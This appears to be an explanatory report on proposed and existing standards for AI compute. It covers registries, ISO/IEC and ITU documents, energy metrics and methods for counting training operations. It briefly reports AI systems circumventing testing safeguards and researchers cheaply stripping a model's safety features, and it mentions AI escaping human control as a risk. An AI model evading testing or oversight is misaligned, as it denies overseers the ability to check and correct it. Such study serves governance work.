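# International standards for the responsible use and distribution of compute in AI research

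## What a standard for AI compute is, and where the proposal came from

Compute is the processing power that developers use to build and run AI, and the chips that supply it. An international standard for compute would be a published, internationally agreed document on who may use large amounts of it, for what purposes and under which conditions. No such standard exists. Behrens, Janků and colleagues proposed one in May 2024 in *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*. They asked the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, to back an institution that would write it. They argued that most AI governance starts too late, around the time a model reaches the public, and that rules on chips would let it start before training.

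### Chips, clusters and training runs

The AI models behind today's chatbots are very large sets of numbers called weights. During training, computers process huge amounts of text, images or other data and gradually adjust the weights to improve the model's outputs. This takes arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. Engineers count the total in floating-point operations (FLOP) and measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

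Rules on compute use both the total number of operations needed to train a model and the speed of a machine in operations per second. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required US developers to notify the government of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It also required owners to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second.

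A cluster is a set of AI chips networked so that they can work on one training run. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips at Amazon's cloud business, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. One H100 can in theory perform about 990 trillion operations a second, but training runs reach only part of that speed. At 30 per cent, the share Sastry and colleagues assume in a cost estimate, the cluster would take about 39 days to perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the estimated total for training OpenAI's GPT-4.

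Most developers rent their chips from a compute provider, an organisation that owns or operates AI chips and lets others use them. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate this market. A standard therefore applies to at least two kinds of organisation, the developers that train models and the compute providers that host the chips.

A model's development stage begins with planning, when the developer settles the design, data and compute budget. Small experiments follow, then the main training run, enhancement such as fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples), testing, and use inside the company. The developer then releases, or deploys, the model, operates and monitors it, and finally retires it. Training takes more compute than any other step in making a model, but most AI compute goes into inference, the running of finished models for users. Amazon's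 cloud business put inference at 90 per cent of its workload. A standard that counts only training operations therefore leaves out most AI compute.

### What makes a document a standard

A standard is a document of agreed requirements or guidance, usually written by a standards body under a set procedure. Nobody has to follow it unless a law or a contract makes it binding. A parliament can make a standard compulsory by citing it in a statute, and a government can require conformity from any firm that wants to sell to it. A law binds everyone within a state's jurisdiction, and the state can punish breaches. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, which then have to impose the duties on companies through their own laws. A company policy binds only the company, and its managers can rewrite it.

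Drafters at ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, use "shall" for a standard's requirements and "should" for its recommendations. An auditor can check compliance with "The owner shall report the cluster's capacity every year", but not with "The owner should consider reporting". An organisation can ignore the recommendation and still claim to conform to the standard.

The 2024 proposal starts from the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, published in October 2023, which consists wholly of guidance on the design, development, deployment and use of the most advanced AI. In the first principle, the G7 asks organisations to take measures before and throughout deployment to "identify, evaluate, and mitigate risks across the AI lifecycle". In the tenth, it encourages work on international technical standards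 and gives watermarking as an example. None of the principles mentions compute. The closest is the sixth, which includes a request to secure servers along with model weights, algorithms and datasets. Behrens and colleagues fairly read the principles as aiming to cover the whole lifecycle, but the idea of using compute standards to do so is their own.

### The consortium, the registry and the impact assessment

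The proposal is a five-page commentary. The Centre for Future Generations, the authors' think tank, notes on its copy that the Istituto Affari Internazionali, an Italian foreign-policy institute, invited them to write it on the occasion of Italy's 2024 G7 presidency.

The proposal is for an International Compute Governance Consortium. The G7 would help to found it, but any state could join and the members would govern it together. It would develop standards for the responsible use and distribution of compute in AI research and development. It would first find out who in government and business owns compute in the member states, and what they do with it. The consortium is also meant as groundwork for a later organisation with a much stronger power, to manage access to compute so that malicious or careless actors cannot get enough to do serious damage.

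Anyone with a large cluster located or operating in a member state would report its location and capacity to a Global Compute Registry. They would also report any change of possession, especially a transfer of part of the cluster to a non-member state. Owners would report who they allow to use the cluster and for what, including the kind of model and the risks they foresee, and would verify each user's identity, much as banks do. The precedent for reporting clusters was the US executive order, but that requirement ended with the order. Every year the registry would publish the amount of compute available worldwide and a projection of its growth. It would need more than its members' reports to work out the worldwide amount.

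The third element, the Compute Resource Impact Assessment, is a protocol for judging economic, environmental and social effects. The consortium would set compute thresholds above which training a powerful system counts as high-risk, and adjust them regularly. It would study how compute is spread across sectors, populations and regions, because the authors believe an uneven distribution holds back low-risk research in poorer regions and widens gaps in growth, education and employment. It would also examine the carbon footprint of clusters and chip manufacturing. These aims can conflict, since a new cluster in a region that lacks one improves the distribution but adds to emissions. The authors give no rule for weighing these effects against each other.

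They also don't give a figure for the threshold, a minimum size for a reportable cluster, or a sample clause. They describe the body that would write a standard and leave its contents to that body.

### The case for starting with compute

The proposal starts from the premise that very advanced AI may pose extreme risks, from disinformation that destabilises governments to systems that escape human control. Present safeguards consist mainly of model evaluations, which test what a model can do and are mostly carried out around deployment. According to the proposal, these evaluations are unreliable because experts do not understand the inner workings of models well enough to generalise from test results, so governance must begin earlier. The proposal focuses on compute because it is easier to control than the other two inputs to a model, algorithms and data, and it calls for international rules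 because the risks cross borders.

For the unreliability of evaluations, they cite one magazine article, from *Time* in March 2024. Events have since strengthened the point. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders cite capable AI systems that recently circumvented testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. If a model can do harm during testing, a check at release comes too late. The complaint about timing is now less convincing. In *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (2026) describes pre-deployment testing by British and American government institutes, under voluntary agreements with the major laboratories, as routine.

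Weak evaluations are also a problem for the proposal itself. The size of a training run is a rough proxy for what the model will be able to do, and it shows nothing about how carefully the developer works. A standard meant to separate safe from unsafe practice will still need tests of some kind.

Sastry and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a stronger argument, because it does not depend on the quality of evaluations. Running a copy of a trained model takes relatively little compute, anyone can share weights that are online, and thieves can steal unpublished weights. Regulators therefore cannot find every deployment. Even limited use can cause disproportionate harm, as when one person designs a pathogen with a model's help and shares the design. Some risks also arise inside the company, even if it never releases the model.

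In the same paper, Sastry and colleagues claim that compute is the easiest input to govern. Using their own judgement rather than measurements, they rate compute, data, algorithms, human talent and the finished model on how easily an outsider can detect each one, how easily its holder can keep others from using it (excludability), how easily anyone can measure it, and how concentrated its supply chain is. Only compute scores high on all four. Data and algorithms score low on detectability, talent scores low on ease of measurement, and a finished model scores low on both.

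Large clusters are detectable because they need industrial buildings, heavy cooling and a lot of power. The paper quotes an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. But satellite images can't show what runs inside a building, and most large data centres hold general-purpose machines. A determined owner could also put a data centre underground.

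Excludability is the strongest of the four properties. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip running one job is unavailable for another, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. Unlike the registry, the later organisation that would manage access depends on this property.

Compute can be measured as hardware capacity, which the consortium would need for its registry, and as the number of operations used to train a model, which it would need for its thresholds. Hardware capacity is easy to measure because chips can be counted and their speeds are known. Sastry and colleagues concede in a footnote that measures of training compute are not yet fully standardised.

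The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. The 2024 registry relies on reports from cluster owners, so it makes no use of this bottleneck. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ramiah et al., 2025) instead proposes that chip makers report production volumes, specifications and sales to an international body. A registry with both sets of reports could look for chips that left the factory but that no cluster owner reported.

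The four properties largely support the choice of compute, at least for large clusters and for now. They give less support to another of the proposal's premises, that models which don't need a large concentration of compute pose no extreme risk. Sastry and colleagues point out that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, a small fraction of GPT-4's total. They also report that researchers stripped the safety features from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. Neither case was a catastrophe, but both show how much can be done with compute far below any likely threshold. Better algorithms also weaken the premise, since each year a given level of performance takes less compute.

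Other premises are asserted without support. The design includes no inspections or penalties, so nothing ensures that owners report accurately. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) goes further by proposing an International AI Agency, modelled on the UN's nuclear watchdog, that would monitor and inspect as well as write standards. Its auditors could eventually enter data centres. Behrens and colleagues say cohesive international action is impossible without major states outside the G7, such as China. They suggest working through the G20, which includes China, but don't explain why China would want to disclose its clusters. They also don't address drawbacks that Sastry and colleagues discuss at length, including leaks of commercial and strategic secrets from a central store of data and the power that such a system would give to whoever runs it.

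### What governments did instead

No government or international body has taken up the proposal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes international compute proposals in general as conceptual or in early negotiation, and finds that the leading ones depend on technology that is not ready, such as meters built into chips. The 2024 registry needs far less technology because owners would simply file reports, so politics is the more likely obstacle.

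The G7 chose voluntary reporting on risk management. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the scheme. According to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the scheme was advanced under the same Italian presidency that Behrens and colleagues wrote for, opened in February 2025 and drew 25 reports in its first round. In the questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, developers explain how they test whether a model is fit to leave the development stage, but no question concerns compute. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a second version, with separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers, and more than 50 organisations pledged to complete it. At the Evian summit in June 2026, G7 leaders agreed on impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing models,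 as the G7 Research Group reports. The weakness of such evaluations had prompted the 2024 proposal.

In July 2026, Accascina found that the United Nations had no arrangement for evaluating training runs and no technical staff who could examine a laboratory's work. The Finnish call, which Norway's prime minister jointly launched in September, is the closest governments have come to the consortium. Its signatories want UN members to explore an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). A developer can calculate a run's compute before it starts, but can tell whether the model has crossed a capability threshold only once training is under way or over. Even a successful institution might therefore lack the early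 trigger that Behrens and colleagues wanted.

The call is still some way from success. It is not binding and creates no agency, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among its 22 initial endorsers, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports. President Trump told the UN the same week that the United States would reject any "globalist" plan to control AI, according to reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου* (2026), a Greek report that draws on the *Wall Street Journal*.

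Anyone drafting a compute standard now has to find the parts that already exist in laws, export rules and technical standards, and decide how to count operations. They then have to set the threshold and its exemptions, the duties of developers and data centres, and the terms on which researchers and countries share compute. They also need a way to check what owners report and a standards body willing to publish the standard.

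## What existing standards already say about compute

Standards bodies have published about a dozen documents on how to record compute, use chips efficiently, link data centres into shared networks and measure energy use. The 2024 proposal also raised the question of when a training run is too risky, which the existing documents leave almost entirely to the developer.

Many of the documents come from the joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), ISO's counterpart for electrical technology. The committee's international standards can contain requirements, as can its technical specifications, which cover subjects where practice is still changing. Its technical reports contain only information. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, calls its standards Recommendations, and they are voluntary, like ISO and IEC standards.

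### Keeping a record of computing resources

The most direct requirement comes from ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology* (2023), the standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run part of its work. Organisations of any size that provide or use AI can adopt the standard.

Under control A.4.5, as quoted by the British consultancy AvISO, an organisation "shall document information about the system and computing resources utilised for the AI system". The accompanying guidance, B.4.5, lists what this record can contain: what the system needs to run, where the machines are, which processing, network and storage resources it uses, what the hardware costs, and what environmental harm the hardware causes, including harm from its manufacture. According to the guidance, a system can need different resources in development,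 deployment and operation.

Both annexes are formally part of the standard, but Annex B consists mostly of "should" statements, according to a University of Edinburgh course. An auditor can therefore require a record, but not any particular figure in it. A developer that rents 20,000 chips could record the provider, region and chip type, omit the number of chips and the length of the run, and still conform.

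The "shall" is also weaker than it looks, because ISO/IEC lets organisations apply the requirements according to risk. They compare their own controls with the list in Annex A and may leave some out if they write down why. A company that trains large models would struggle to justify leaving out A.4.5, but it initially makes that decision itself.

NIST, the US government's standards institute, has matched the clauses of a late draft of 42001 to its own AI risk management framework. It pairs B.4.5, alongside the clauses on data, tools and staff, with an item on keeping an inventory of AI systems. This scheme treats compute as one resource among several, and the record stays inside the company. The Global Compute Registry that Behrens and colleagues proposed would need much the same information, but in fixed fields and sent to someone outside the company.

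The European standards body CEN approved the standard without changes on 13 March 2026. The national standards bodies of 34 countries had until September to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards, but companies in those countries are not required to follow it.

### Compute in the life cycle

A second standard, ISO/IEC 5338, sets out the processes for building, running and retiring an AI system. It extends two older standards for systems and software engineering. It keeps many of their processes unchanged, adds AI-specific advice to others, and introduces three new ones for acquiring knowledge, preparing data, and checking that a model in use still performs well. India has adopted the standard word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — AI System Life Cycle Processes* (2024).

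None of the three is about compute. The clause on managing infrastructure, where compute would most obviously fit, only refers to the two older standards, so on paper a company manages a cluster of 20,000 AI chips by the same process as a payroll server.

The passage on compute comes much later, in the part on operating a finished system, although it is mainly about training. Training can take considerable computing power and memory, and sometimes dedicated hardware. The resulting cost and carbon footprint "can become a consideration" in deciding how often to train, which algorithm to choose, or whether to use machine learning at all. In ISO's drafting rules, "can" expresses a possibility, so the sentence neither requires nor recommends anything, and a company could conform without estimating the compute for a training run.

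To conform, an organisation must carry out every process, activity and task in the standard, or justify and document each omission. If a system affects safety, its developer must also keep an audit trail that covers the origin of the data, the risk analysis and the decisions taken. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition gives the choice of one model over another as an example of a decision worth recording. Drafters could add planned and actual training compute to the same trail without inventing a new process.

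### Chips and how well they work

Any compute standard has to define which hardware it covers. ISO/IEC TR 17903, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of machine learning computing devices* (2024), a technical report without requirements, is the closest thing to a shared vocabulary. It defines a machine learning computing device as one "that can be specifically used for accelerating machine learning computing", which includes both training and running models. The definition has no minimum speed, so it covers both an Nvidia H100 and the small AI processor in a phone. A standard for large clusters would need to add its own minimum.

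Operations per second are a poor guide to a chip's real output, according to an ISO/IEC report. Chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and how long they wait depends on the task. Throughput, such as the number of images or sentences processed per second, is a better guide for buyers. For ways to measure performance in both training and inference, the report refers to IEEE 2937, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers.

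Buyers can use sentences per second to choose a chip, but regulators setting a threshold for both language and image models can't compare that figure with images per second. A count of operations has the same unit for both, so it suits a threshold better, even though it is a poor guide to the quality of the result. IEEE 2937 could help estimate how much of a chip's theoretical speed a typical job achieves.

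Two details in the report affect how operations are counted. Chips work with numbers of different lengths, commonly 8, 16 or 32 bits. Another IEEE standard, 754, defines the usual formats for numbers with a decimal part. If a chip cannot handle a long number, its software may shorten the number, or split it and process the parts one after another. Splitting turns one operation in the program into several on the chip, so a counting rule has to state whether it counts operations in the program or on the chip.

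No international standard sets a common list of operators, the basic functions such as matrix multiplication that a chip's software offers. Manufacturers define their own, and functions with similar names can differ in meaning, so a tool that counted operations by logging these functions would need a separate translation for each manufacturer.

The newest ISO/IEC document on compute, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on machine learning model training efficiency optimization* (TS 42112), came out in June 2026. Efficiency here means a shorter training time, less hardware, or better use of the hardware. Much of the advice for compute providers is about avoiding idle chips. For example, when one machine fails in a large synchronised run, many others may have to wait. Developers should therefore save checkpoints, copies of the half-trained model from which they can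 resume. Poor scheduling can also overload some chips while leaving others idle.

ISO/IEC describes the aim as lower consumption and cost "without compromising model or dataset scale", and does not question the size of the project. It lists even security and robustness as factors because of their effect on training time. Secure storage adds work, for instance, while a robust model may need less retraining. The example in the annex is a recommendation system for an online shop.

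Using hardware more efficiently shortens a run without changing the number of operations it takes. If the cluster in the earlier GPT-4 example ran at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed instead of 30, the run would take about 29 days instead of 39. A standard that counted chip-hours would show this as a drop of a quarter, while one that counted operations would show no change. Other advice in the document, such as choosing a more suitable algorithm, can also reduce the number of operations.

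Efficiency also doesn't necessarily reduce total compute use. ISO/IEC expects providers to save hardware on each training task so that they can serve more customers, which is good for access but gives no reason to expect less training overall.

### Networks that pool compute

ITU has written a series of Recommendations on the "computing power network", which would use a telecommunications network to give users access to spare computing capacity scattered over many data centres. The first, Y.2501 (ITU, 2021), describes the basic design. Data centres pass information about their computing, storage and network resources through the network's control plane, the part that decides where traffic goes. The network compares this information with what a user needs and the state of its connections, then assigns the job. The design also covers transactions, so that users could buy capacity through the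 network.

All five organisations behind Y.2501, ITU's *Computing Power Network* (2021), were Chinese. Its work record lists three state telecoms operators, Huawei and a Beijing university. The series has grown quickly since August 2025, when ITU published a vocabulary, *Computing power networks* (2025), that defines computing power and the roles of provider, consumer and resource node. An international compute standard needs to define the same roles.

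Another part of the series, ITU's *Computing power network* (2025), numbered Y.2502, describes something close to a registry. It sets out how a network discovers, registers, identifies and allocates resources. The entries are used to find a free machine, so they need to be accurate only for scheduling. The Recommendation excludes authentication and allocation across several networks, which a global registry would have to handle. The network also authenticates only resources, so a compute provider would still need to check its customers separately.

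The remaining documents concern running the network. ITU's *Requirements for computing power network management* (M.3374, 2025) sets requirements for configuring the network, handling faults and tracking performance, with a virtual-reality video service as its worked example. ITU's *Computing power network* (Y.2503, 2025) adapts the next generation of telecoms networks to allocate compute. The latest document, ITU's *Requirements and architecture of Computing Power Network control layer for network resource* (Y.2505, 2026), came into force in August. These documents treat an AI training run as one more job to place, and none has AI training as its subject.

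China is doing similar work at home on a larger scale. In October 2025 its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft guideline with plans for more than 50 compute standards by 2027. In January 2026 work began on 12 national projects on measuring, monitoring, pooling and scheduling compute. A regulator would also need to measure and monitor compute to know who holds how much. If China settles these methods first, an international standard may have to adopt them or at least provide a conversion, particularly to win Chinese support.

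### Energy, water and carbon

Many metrics already exist for the environmental effects of compute. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Environmental sustainability aspects of AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 20226, 2025), a 61-page technical report, surveys them. It covers hardware from mining to disposal and AI systems from initial planning to retirement. Like all ISO/IEC technical reports, it sets no requirements, and ISO/IEC calls its metrics "potential".

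Several existing standards define metrics for data centres. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the energy the whole site uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.1 means that cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply add 10 per cent to the computing equipment's energy use. Water usage effectiveness is the litres of water used for every kilowatt-hour the computing equipment consumes, and carbon usage effectiveness is the kilograms of carbon dioxide emitted for every kilowatt-hour it consumes.

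These ratios describe the building and say nothing about the work done inside it. A cluster that trains nothing useful can have an excellent PUE. To assess a particular job, ISO/IEC also lists Software Carbon Intensity, which is calculated as

(E × I + M) ÷ R

where E is the energy used, I the carbon emitted per unit of that energy, M a share of the emissions from making the hardware, and R a chosen unit of output, such as one training run or a thousand answers to users. The result depends heavily on R. A model that is costly to train but popular looks bad per training run and good per answer.

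The same report lists ways to reduce the damage, including reusing existing models, choosing the location, and carbon-aware scheduling and pausing, in which a developer shifts or interrupts a job according to how clean the electricity is at the time. Pausing a large run is practical only because developers save checkpoints. This would work just as well if they had to stop for a safety review, although idle chips would still cost money.

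European law goes further than these voluntary documents. Under Annex XI of the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, must document the compute and time they used for training and the model's energy consumption, which they may estimate from the compute if they don't know it. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. The Act exempts some open-source models, but not those it classes as posing systemic risk.

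The Act has no method for calculating the energy figure. Article 40(2) requires the European Commission to ask standards bodies for documents on reporting and improving the use of energy and other resources, and on developing general-purpose models energy-efficiently. Under Article 53(5), the Commission can also set its own methods for measuring compute and energy, so that the figures are comparable and verifiable. Energy is one of the few areas where a law already calls for a compute standard.

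Meta's Llama 3.1 405B shows why the method matters. In the model card, the description it published with the model in 2024, Meta reported 30.84 million GPU-hours of training on H100 chips, each rated at 700 watts, or 0.7 kilowatts. Multiplying the two gives

30.84 million hours × 0.7 kW = 21.6 million kWh, or about 22 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

That covers only the chips, but the ordinary processors, memory, fans and network equipment in their servers also draw power. In Sastry and colleagues' example, 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, or about 1.25 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the run would have used about 39 GWh, plus cooling and other overheads, which the PUE measures.

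| What the figure includes | Calculation | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 30.84 million hours × 0.7 kW | 22 GWh |
| Chips, servers and network | 30.84 million hours × 1.25 kW | 39 GWh |
| Whole site, efficient (PUE 1.1) | 39 GWh × 1.1 | 42 GWh |
| Whole site, less efficient (PUE 1.5) | 39 GWh × 1.5 | 58 GWh |

The highest of the four figures for the same training run is more than two and a half times the lowest. All four probably overstate the energy somewhat, because equipment rarely draws its full rated power throughout a run. Only a meter would show the actual energy use, and in a rented data centre the compute provider owns the meter. A reporting standard would therefore also have to require the provider to pass on the readings.

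Carbon figures vary even more. For the same run, Meta reported 8,930 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by the location-based method, which applies the average emissions of the local electricity grid. It reported zero by the market-based method, which gives credit for renewable energy that a company buys, because Meta buys enough to match its whole consumption. Both methods are established, and ISO/IEC devotes a subsection to the difference between a physical supply of renewable energy, purchase agreements and offsets. If a standard required only "carbon emissions", each company could report the lower figure.

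Energy reporting gives regulators some idea of the scale of a run, since more arithmetic generally takes more electricity. But a run on newer chips can perform many more operations with the same energy. A model's energy use also does not indicate whether it is dangerous.

### Whether a training run should go ahead

The main documents, set side by side, concentrate on efficiency, compatibility, energy and records.

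| Document | Status | What it requires or advises | Lifecycle stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, control A.4.5 | International standard, 2023; European standard, 2026 | Requires a record of computing resources, unless the organisation justifies leaving the control out | All |
| ISO/IEC 5338, Bureau of Indian Standards edition | International standard, 2023 | Requires general infrastructure management; names the cost and carbon of compute as possible considerations | All, with compute under operation |
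| ISO/IEC TR 17903 | Technical report, 2024 | No requirements; describes AI chips and their performance | Training and inference |
| IEEE 2937 | Standard | Defines ways to measure the performance of AI hardware | Training and inference |
| ISO/IEC TS 42112 | Technical specification, 2026 | Advises on faster training with less hardware | Training |
| ISO/IEC TR 20226 | Technical report, 2025 | No requirements; lists measures of energy, water and carbon | All, plus mining and waste |
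| ITU Y.2501 | Recommendation, 2021 | Describes a network that allocates compute | Any job on the network |
| ITU Y.2502 | Recommendation, 2025 | Sets requirements for registering and allocating resources within one network | Any job on the network |
| ITU M.3374 | Recommendation, 2025 | Sets requirements for configuration, faults and performance | Running the network |
| Chinese compute standards | Draft guideline, 2025; 12 national projects since January 2026 | Projects cover measuring, monitoring, pooling and scheduling | Not specific to one stage |
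| EU AI Act, Annex XI | Law | Requires documentation of training compute and energy | Mainly training |

Standards sometimes raise the question of whether to train a model. Under the life cycle standard, an organisation decides whether to build an AI system or a conventional one at the end of the first stage, after considering risks and the needs of those affected. The standard also has organisations regularly check that their projects still justify the investment. Its passage on operation allows for a company to give up machine learning because of the cost or carbon footprint.

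The ISO/IEC management standard also requires an organisation to assess the risks and possible impact of its AI systems, and a company that took the results seriously might well cancel a training run. But in these cases the organisation sets its own criteria and makes its own decision, and no amount of compute triggers a further requirement. A developer could train the largest model in history without asking anyone outside the company and still conform to every document in the table.

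Work in progress is unlikely to change this soon. In June 2026 ISO listed more than 90 published and planned documents under the joint AI committee, and none had a title about approving or limiting training runs. Titles are weak evidence, since the documents then being prepared on human oversight and the risks of generative AI could contain a relevant clause. But requiring outside approval would be a large departure for a committee whose main standards are meant to suit any organisation.

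The main reason for the gap is probably generality. A rule that must work for a hospital, a bank and a laboratory training the most advanced models can prescribe a procedure, but it can hardly set a limit on compute. The University of Edinburgh course on 42001 teaches that standards become more prescriptive as their field becomes more specialised. A separate standard for very large training runs could therefore be much stricter than 42001 and still follow normal practice.

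ISO/IEC 25623, a planned framework for describing machine learning models, was at an early stage when ISO listed it in June. If its drafters included fields for training compute and energy, developers could report both in a common format, and the EU could refer to the standard when deciding how to measure them.

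## Counting the compute used in training

A standard field for training compute is useful only if two developers who did the same work would enter the same number. Today their numbers might differ because each developer can choose how to measure operations and which ones to include. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, examines both choices. The counting rules in the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) draw on advice from the same pool of experts but differ from the study on several points, and for some models these differences determine whether the EU's strictest duties apply.

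### From chips or from parameters

With the hardware method, a developer starts from the machines:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × duration × utilisation

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure in FLOP/s, and duration is in seconds. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run achieves, typically 20 to 60 per cent for language models. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds up the results.

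With the parameter method, the developer starts from the model and its data:

compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of active parameters, the adjustable numbers (mostly weights) that the model uses for each piece of input. D is the number of training tokens, which are short pieces of text. In Meta's Llama 3 models, an English token averages almost four characters.

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction. The chip multiplies each active parameter by an input and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. The backward pass works out how to correct the model, using two calculations that are each about as large as the forward pass. One finds how much each parameter contributed to the error, and the other finds how much the inputs to each layer contributed, so that the correction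 can continue in the layer before. Together they add four operations per parameter. Training a model with a billion active parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²¹ operations.

Some developers freeze part of a model and train only the rest. The chip doesn't calculate corrections for the frozen parameters, so each one takes four operations per token instead of six.

The hardware method counts all the work the chips did, whatever the training technique, so it cannot show how much compute each technique used. Current tools cannot measure utilisation separately when two programs share a chip. The method also leaves out work done on other companies' machines. The developer has to record the number and type of chips, the number format, the running time and the utilisation. Erben and colleagues would let developers submit averages instead of logs for each chip. Those logs would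 be unwieldy, since some hardware in a cluster of 100,000 chips fails about every half hour.

A developer can apply the parameter method before training starts, and to each stage of training separately. The formula needs only two numbers per stage, but companies often treat both as trade secrets. A more exact count also requires the model's design, the lengths of the training texts and a diagram of how data moves between stages. If a regulator wants a single method, Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method, because it is simple, works for any technique and exposes less confidential information.

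The hardware-based and parameter-based methods of estimating training compute are not fully independent. Nvidia's instructions for timing Llama 3.1 405B show how engineers calculate utilisation. They multiply the number of operations per training sequence, taken from the model's design, by the number of sequences processed per second, then divide by the combined peak speed of the chips. A hardware estimate that uses this utilisation figure therefore already includes a count based on parameters. If the two methods agree, the training hours, speed and number of tokens are consistent with each other, but a mistake in the operations per token would distort both results.

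### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

Meta has published almost everything needed to count Llama 3.1 405B. The model has 405 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The short formula's result matches the training budget in Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Erben and colleagues' more detailed count gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, so the formula's result is about 6 per cent too low.

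The difference comes from attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. The short formula omits attention, which takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. Attention increases the formula's result by a fraction roughly equal to the length of the text divided by 12 times the model's width, the number of values that represent each token. Llama's width is 16,384. Meta used texts of 8,192 tokens for most of the run, and at that length attention adds about 4 per cent. Late in the run Meta lengthened the texts in steps to 131,072 tokens, where attention adds about 67 per cent, but that stage used only about 5 per cent of all tokens. The weighted average is about 7 per cent, which brings the total to 4.07 × 10²⁵, almost exactly the study's figure.

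The European Commission's test for when developers may ignore attention in counting compute seems to contain a drafting error. It requires the number of parameters to be well above a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. A model with a billion parameters would pass even with inputs of several billion tokens, although attention would then take up nearly all the compute. The test would make sense if it compared the length of the input with the model's width. A standard should include the corrected test, particularly as developers train on longer texts.

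The hardware method can start from the same 30.84 million GPU-hours on Meta's model card as the earlier energy estimate. The H100's peak speed, 989 trillion operations per second according to Nvidia, applies to BF16, the 16-bit format in which Meta measured utilisation. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, utilisation was between 38 and 43 per cent depending on the stage. At 40 per cent, the calculation is

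30.84 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.40 = 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This estimate is about 8 per cent above the detailed count. Lost time could explain the gap. During one 54-day period, 466 interruptions, most of them unplanned, stopped the job. Meta reports only that more than 90 per cent of the elapsed time went into useful training. If a tenth of the GPU-hours on the model card were lost time, the estimate drops to 4.0 × 10²⁵. The card defines training time as the total GPU time required to train the model, which leaves unclear whether this includes lost time. It also doesn't separate the main run from later fine-tuning, although Erben and colleagues estimate that one fine-tuning stage took only about 1 per cent as much compute as the main run.

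| Count for Llama 3.1 405B | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Parameter method, short formula | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Parameter method with attention, from Erben and colleagues | 4.06 × 10²⁵ |
| Hardware method, 40% utilisation, a tenth of the time lost | 4.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Hardware method, 40% utilisation | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Hardware method, 50% utilisation | 5.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Hardware method, 40% utilisation, peak speed for the wrong number format | 8.8 × 10²⁵ |

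The last two rows show how poor inputs affect the result. The European Commission assumes 50 per cent utilisation in its worked examples, where it knows only the GPU-hours. For Llama, that assumption gives a result 35 per cent above the detailed count. The H100's peak speed is twice as high in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, so using the 8-bit figure from the data sheet for a 16-bit training run doubles the total.

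Llama is also an unusually well-documented model. Across 23 models whose developers disclosed enough for both methods, Erben and colleagues found that the results differed on average by a factor of 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They propose that developers report both figures and that regulators use a mean of the two. Their main text specifies the geometric mean (the square root of the product), but the annex specifies the harmonic mean, which is always slightly lower when the figures differ. A standard has to specify one of them, because in rare cases the choice determines whether a model exceeds a threshold. For estimates of 0.75 × 10²⁵ and 1.35 × 10²⁵, the geometric mean is just above 10²⁵, the EU's threshold for its strictest duties, and the harmonic mean is just below it.

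### Which operations belong to a model

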